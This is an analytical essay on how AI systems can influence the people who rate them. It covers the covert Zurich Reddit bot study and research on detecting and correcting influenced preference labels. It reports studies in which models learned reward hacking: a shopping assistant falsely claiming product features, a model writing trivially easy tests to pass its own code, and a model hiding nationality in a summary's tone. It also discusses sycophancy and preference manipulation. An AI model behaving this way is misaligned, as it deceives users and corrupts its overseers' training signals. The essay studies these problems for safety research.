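Accounts differ on what the university's ethics committee decided. iAfrica reported that it approved the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't legally binding. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues, 2025) quotes the committee's advice to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The paper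 also reports that the researchers later changed the experiment without notifying the committee.

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers hadn't followed the recommendations. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a reason not to tell users about the bots, since people who know they are arguing with a bot may be harder to persuade. But there were alternatives. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators as saying that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

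Radivojevic and colleagues built another alternative, a private social network for research. Everyone who joins signs a research agreement and learns that some accounts may be bots, though researchers need not reveal which ones. Participants thus agree in advance to a limited deception. Some will be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the results may understate how well covert persuasion works, but that seems an acceptable drawback of getting consent first.

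The Zurich study would have struggled to meet the US conditions for waiving consent. The information scientist Casey Fiesler said that manipulating people in online communities through deception without consent isn't low-risk, and the alternatives weaken any claim that the research was impracticable without a waiver. A board with US powers could also have refused the study, which the Zurich committee apparently couldn't, so the case partly supports having stronger boards. Even a strong board relies heavily on researchers to report changes to their studies, though it can decide that some projects need checking through other sources.

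The experiment also harmed people who never argued with a bot. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. Under the US criteria, boards weigh risks to research subjects, so they could easily underweight damage to a whole community. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* discusses a statement urging ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to consider community safety.

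### Lighter or different oversight

Most ratings carry very little risk, and the Common Rule already has lighter requirements for low-risk research. For example, it exempts taste tests of wholesome food, and it lets one experienced reviewer approve certain kinds of minimal-risk research, although only the full board can reject it. Asking someone which of two condolence letters reads better is a lot like a taste test, unlike having them spend four weeks with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship.

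An AI company could divide its tests along similar lines. Outside reviewers would approve a standing plan for routine comparisons. The plan would limit what the company could change and list the signs of harm that would stop a test. Cursor could then keep releasing a new version every few hours without seeking approval each time. Tests would need separate review if they lasted for weeks, changed how a model responds to people's emotions, or were likely to involve users in distress. This would address much of Meyer's worry that heavy review discourages companies from running useful comparisons.

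AI developers could ask for less than full informed consent and still improve on a setting that allows training by default. When researchers ask for broad consent, they must describe the kinds of research they may do, what information they may use, how long they may keep it and who might receive it. If they won't give participants details of particular studies, they must also warn participants that they might have refused to take part in some of those studies. A setting that allows training on a user's data could provide the same information in a few sentences and stay off until the user turned it on.

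An auditor is better suited than an ethics board to checking the labels. Board members know how to judge consent and harm, but few could tell whether flattery had distorted a reward model. They can invite experts to help, but those experts can't vote. To examine whether the model had influenced its judges, an auditor could borrow a board's lack of a stake in the outcome and its power to observe the work as it happens.

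Independence would be difficult to guarantee in either role. The Common Rule requires only one unaffiliated member, so the other four people on a board of five can work for the institution whose research they review. Organisations without a university's board can pay an independent one, but a board that often refuses may lose business if its clients can choose another reviewer next time. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing every refusal and every recommendation they overrode.

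## How can influenced preference data be detected, repaired or avoided?

Auditors and developers can rarely tell from a finished dataset which labels a model influenced. Their job is much easier if the people who collected the labels kept some judges away from that influence and recorded the conditions in which the others worked.

### Collecting the labels

The simplest safeguard is to use judges who haven't recently talked to the model they are judging, so they have had no chance to grow attached to it or pick up its habits of speech. But as assistants spread, people who don't use them become harder to find and less typical of the people the model will serve. Newcomers also don't know what an assistant is like to use after a month, and Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests they would overrate warmth.

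Developers can also record the conditions under which annotators produce each label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions may systematically change what annotators reward. It presents this claim as plausible but in need of testing, and proposes an audit to test it. A useful record would include the length of the annotator's shift, any AI suggestions on the screen, and how recently she had used the model. Collecting these details takes little effort, though asking about people's chatbot use intrudes on their privacy.

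If the labelling tool offers AI suggestions, it can withhold them until the annotator has answered and then let her revise. The developer keeps both answers, the first as her own judgement and the second to show how far the suggestion moved her. Withholding suggestions may add less time than it seems to, since annotators in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues worked no faster with suggestions than without them. But an annotator who expects help may rush her first answer, and after 500 suggestions she may have learned to judge as the model does, so some annotators should never see suggestions.

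Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. Because people interpret broad criteria differently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest splitting "high quality" into narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. They would also let annotators answer "unsure" without penalty, and they warn that people in a hurry judge by superficial features. Each label will cost more if a team follows this advice.

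Developers can also replace the single overall choice with separate criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and these decisions are weighted and combined into a score. Suppose the criteria for a condolence letter are that it names the person who died (weight 2), gives no advice (weight 1) and sounds like the sender (weight 3). Letter A names the person and gives no advice, so it scores 3. Letter B gives no advice and sounds like the sender, so it scores 4. The developer can see why B won, and a compliment to the user adds nothing to the score unless a criterion rewards it. The method can't detect influence on the criteria, however. The woman who has come to prefer getting finished messages to send her sister might well list "ready to send" as a criterion.

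*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models in law, uses a stricter procedure. Legal annotators write the criteria, and fixed rules or an AI model then score the answers. The team selects pairs of answers with clearly different scores, has an annotator check each pair against the criteria, and keeps only the pairs on which the annotator agrees with the automatic preference. This makes sense for a test that needs reliable answers, but it would be risky for training data because it would remove every case in which the annotator disagreed with the automatic preference and keep those in which the annotator simply deferred to it.

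### Asking again when people know the outcome

When someone rates advice before acting on it, the rating is partly a prediction of how well the advice will work, and the model can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting feedback after the outcome instead. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings that customers gave after a simulation had shown them what they had bought.

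The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one assistant or the other. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products had it. They rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and decided whether to return the product.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
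|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

One of the two assistants had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, but a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two equally good.

Simulating the outcome lets evaluators judge in hindsight without a long wait, and the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome if its claims can't affect how the simulation represents the product. But the method suits questions with a checkable result, such as whether a screen is 8K. There is no such test for a message to a sister. Hindsight also wouldn't protect someone like Bob, who is glad to have become a conspiracy theorist.

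Waiting for real outcomes is slower, and some participants drop out. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, sessions were at most three days apart and participants were paid $12 an hour. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. A company that asked chatbot users to return after six months would probably lose a larger share, and those who returned might be the ones who liked the product most.

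### Detecting influence by random assignment

An easy way to detect changes in annotators' answers is to give them the same set of comparisons every few months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such calibration tasks, along with periodic audits, for annotators whose labels drift over time. These tasks show whether answers have changed but not why, since new instructions or boredom could have the same effect as a persuasive model.

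Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't settle the cause either, because people who already like an assistant's style will use it more. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a user's objective can influence both the prompts she writes and the answers she prefers. In the original version of the HH-RLHF dataset, the type of prompt and the user's objective match perfectly. The data therefore can't show how people who wanted helpfulness would have judged answers to prompts written by people with a different objective.

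Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people who have never used its assistant and randomly picks 500 of them to use it for two weeks. Everyone then chooses between two answers with the same content, one in the assistant's style and one in a plainer style. Among those who used the assistant, 310 (62%) prefer its style, compared with 250 (50%) of the others.

The difference is 12 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

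1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 500) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 50% share gives a gap in reward of zero, and a 62% share gives ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. A reward model trained on the exposed group's choices would therefore credit the style with about 0.49 because of exposure alone. If a language model started out using both styles equally often, training with a β of 0.25 would make it use the favoured style about 88% of the time.

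The experiment shows that the assistant influenced people, but not whether it did so legitimately. Perhaps the assistant puts its main point first, and people learned over two weeks that this saves them time. Or perhaps it opens every answer with a compliment, and they got used to being praised. Either explanation could produce the same 62%. A third group could use a version without compliments. If that group's preference for the style rose by 3 points instead of 12, compliments would explain most of the shift. The developer would still have to judge whether praise is an acceptable way to increase people's preference for a style.

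Such experiments can't identify which individual labels depended on exposure. They need many people when the effect is small, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many. Two weeks is too short to detect the effects of a year of companionship, and if people in the unexposed group talk to similar chatbots, the comparison will understate the influence. The developer must also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who stop using the assistant. Suppose 60 people who disliked the style stopped using the assistant and the developer left them out. The share preferring the style would become 310 out of 440, or 70%, and the effect would appear to be 20 points.

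Wu found that statistical tests could detect flipped labels even when only 10% of labels were flipped, but only with several trained reward models or a reference known to be clean. Labels from the experiment's unexposed group, who haven't used the assistant, can serve as that reference, at least for influence from this assistant.

### Excluding, reweighting or asking again

When a developer finds influence that it considers improper, discarding the labels of the people most affected can make the data worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 200 daily users and 800 occasional users. Before they started using it, 70% of the daily users and 40% of the occasional users preferred warm replies, which is 46% of all users. After a year, the share has risen to 90% among daily users and is still 40% among occasional users.

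| Treatment | Share preferring warmth | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 50% | Nothing more |
| Exclude daily users | 40% | A rule for who counts as a daily user |
| Halve daily users' weight | About 46% | The right weight |
| Correct daily users' labels with a trial | 46% | A randomised trial on similar people |
| Ask daily users again after a break | Depends on how much of the change lasts | Time, and users willing to stop |

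Excluding the daily users turns an overestimate of 4 points into an underestimate of 6. These users liked warmth more than other people did before they used the chatbot, which may be why they used it so much. Excluding them removes their original preference from the data along with the chatbot's influence, so the next model will serve them worse.

Halving their weight gives almost the right answer here, but only by luck. A weight of one-third would give a share of about 44%, and a developer who didn't already know that the original share was 46% couldn't tell which weight was better.

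A randomised trial offers a firmer basis for a correction. If it showed that daily use raises the preference for warmth by 20 points, the developer could count each daily user's vote for warmth as 0.78 of a vote (70/90) and each vote against it as 3 votes (30/10). This restores the 70% share. But the 20 people who voted against warmth now count as 60, so a few unusual people among them could distort the result.

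*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) sets out a more general way to model the problem. Each label reflects either the preference the developer wants to learn or one of k biases. If bias i produces a share εᵢ of the labels, the share that reflects the wanted preference is

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ)

To correct for a bias, the developer must already know about it or have examples of its effects. Experiments could supply examples of flattery, but an influence that nobody has thought of would stay in the data.

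Asking people again is the best choice when the developer is unsure whether a preference will last. But people change their minds anyway, as they did in the kidney study, so the developer should also ask some occasional users again. If 15% of daily users change their answers after a break and 10% of occasional users do too, only the extra 5 percentage points suggest that the break made a difference. Keswani and colleagues also suggest telling people when their answers are inconsistent. A developer could show a user both of her answers and ask which one she stands by and why.

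Her reply may not reveal a truer preference. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and conclude that asking is itself an intervention. A developer should at least use the same kind of question both times, to avoid mistaking an effect of the format for a change in her preference.

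### Training that gives influence less reward

Repairing old labels doesn't stop the next model from learning a new way to win approval, so developers can also change how training assigns credit. For example, they can shorten the optimisation horizon by crediting each reply only with the reward that immediately follows, as RLHF on single replies roughly does already. This removes the direct reward for slow influence, such as making someone dependent. Developers lengthen the horizon when they credit early replies with a whole conversation's ratings or with the user's return the next day.

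*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested short horizons on language models. The method rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It scored well, but its code did badly on independent tests. The short-horizon method led to a lower measured score but better code.

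This resembles a model influencing its judges, because the model helped set the standard for its own work. But the method works only when the influence and the reward come at different steps. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, and that training still rewards a model for making the overseer think a step will turn out well. They don't recommend the method for current systems, partly because it can stop a model from finding good strategies that people don't foresee.

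They also argue against the outcome-based feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based its reward on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Feedback based on outcomes can expose a false claim about a television, but it also gives a model an incentive to influence those outcomes. That risk seems worth taking to expose false claims in shopping advice from today's chatbots, but it might not be for more capable systems that act over many steps.

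Short horizons can also hide harm. In their 2024 analysis of changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait attracts clicks at first but later erodes users' trust, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will keep recommending it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A developer can instead keep a long horizon and penalise changes in what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a content recommender. They trained a model on past choices to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then scored each recommendation by the user's current preferences, her initial ones, and those she would have developed under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

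Without the penalty, the recommender scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their starting ones and −1.09 by those they would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the first score, which reflects the engagement a company would normally measure, fell by about 30%. The researchers trained the system to raise the total, so that gain is expected. The penalty still worked when they trained the recommender on predicted users rather than the simulation's true ones, which is more encouraging.

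The method is demanding because the developer has to assume how people's choices reflect their preferences and pick a baseline of safe change. Any change outside that baseline counts against the system, even a welcome one such as Diana's new liking for exercise. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the system, and they don't claim that the results carry over to real people.

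Path-specific objectives remove the reward for changing people without penalising the change itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies them to "delicate states", such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which a good outcome is hard to define. The method scores an action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. In the earlier café example, 60% of people approved of a forecast alone and 70% approved of the same forecast with praise. If mood is the delicate state and the default is no praise, the praised forecast also scores 60%, so praise that works only by lifting someone's mood earns no extra reward.

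The researchers illustrate the idea with an agent fetching an ice cream. It can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river to clear a shortcut for a reward of 10. A path-specific objective scores the shortcut as if the person were still standing there, so the agent has no reason to push. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the shortcut. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to change its users' tastes but would still adapt to tastes that it had changed by accident.

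A system can change users' preferences a lot by accident. In a test on a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing a system's incentive to influence users makes it safe only if people are fairly resistant to unintended influence.

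Chatbots would be harder to train this way than these simple recommenders, because a conversation can affect someone's mood, beliefs and habits at once. A developer could estimate the default for a single reply by randomly withholding praise from some users. But over many replies, as the 2022 paper acknowledges, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so the developer would have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

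### AI judges and written principles

Instead of asking people, who can be influenced, a developer might have an AI model judge answers against written principles. Such a judge has no personal plans for a chatbot to flatter, and it doesn't get lonely or tired. Good principles also seem to reduce some of the biases AI judges have. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that follows general written principles and generates specific criteria for each pair of answers. The judge scored 93.3 on a test of how reliable judges are under common biases, such as favouring longer answers or their own answers. The best earlier system it was compared with scored 82.0.

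AI judges can be influenced in other ways. Most of the judges Wu tested changed their verdicts when pressed to reconsider without being given a reason, and a model in training could learn to include such pressure in its answers.

Developers also tend to check AI judges against human judgments. Another test in *Open Rubric System* measures how well a judge predicts people's preferences. If chatbots have influenced the preferences in a test like this, a judge influenced in the same way will score higher than one that wasn't. Labels from people without recent exposure to chatbots would make a better test, so developers still need to collect some human labels carefully, even if they replace them in training.

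People also supply the standard that the judge applies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models using written criteria for each question and found that criteria developed from reference answers were more accurate than those developed without them. A judge with good criteria therefore still relies on whoever wrote the reference answers. Principles may leave more to the judge. If the principle is to reward "supportive" replies, the judge's own training will largely determine whether praising a bad café plan counts as support.

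Written principles don't solve the problem of standing either. A principle that a few employees drafted quickly may be free of AI influence but have no more authority over millions of users than the clicks it replaces. Coyne's suggestion of a representative group whose decisions bind the developer would give the principles a better claim to authority. Influence on that group would also be more serious, because if the developer's assistant helped draft a principle, it could affect every later judgement, not just one label. But a developer can protect such a group far more easily than its users. It can give the members opposing arguments, let them question experts, and ask them not to use the assistant until they have voted.
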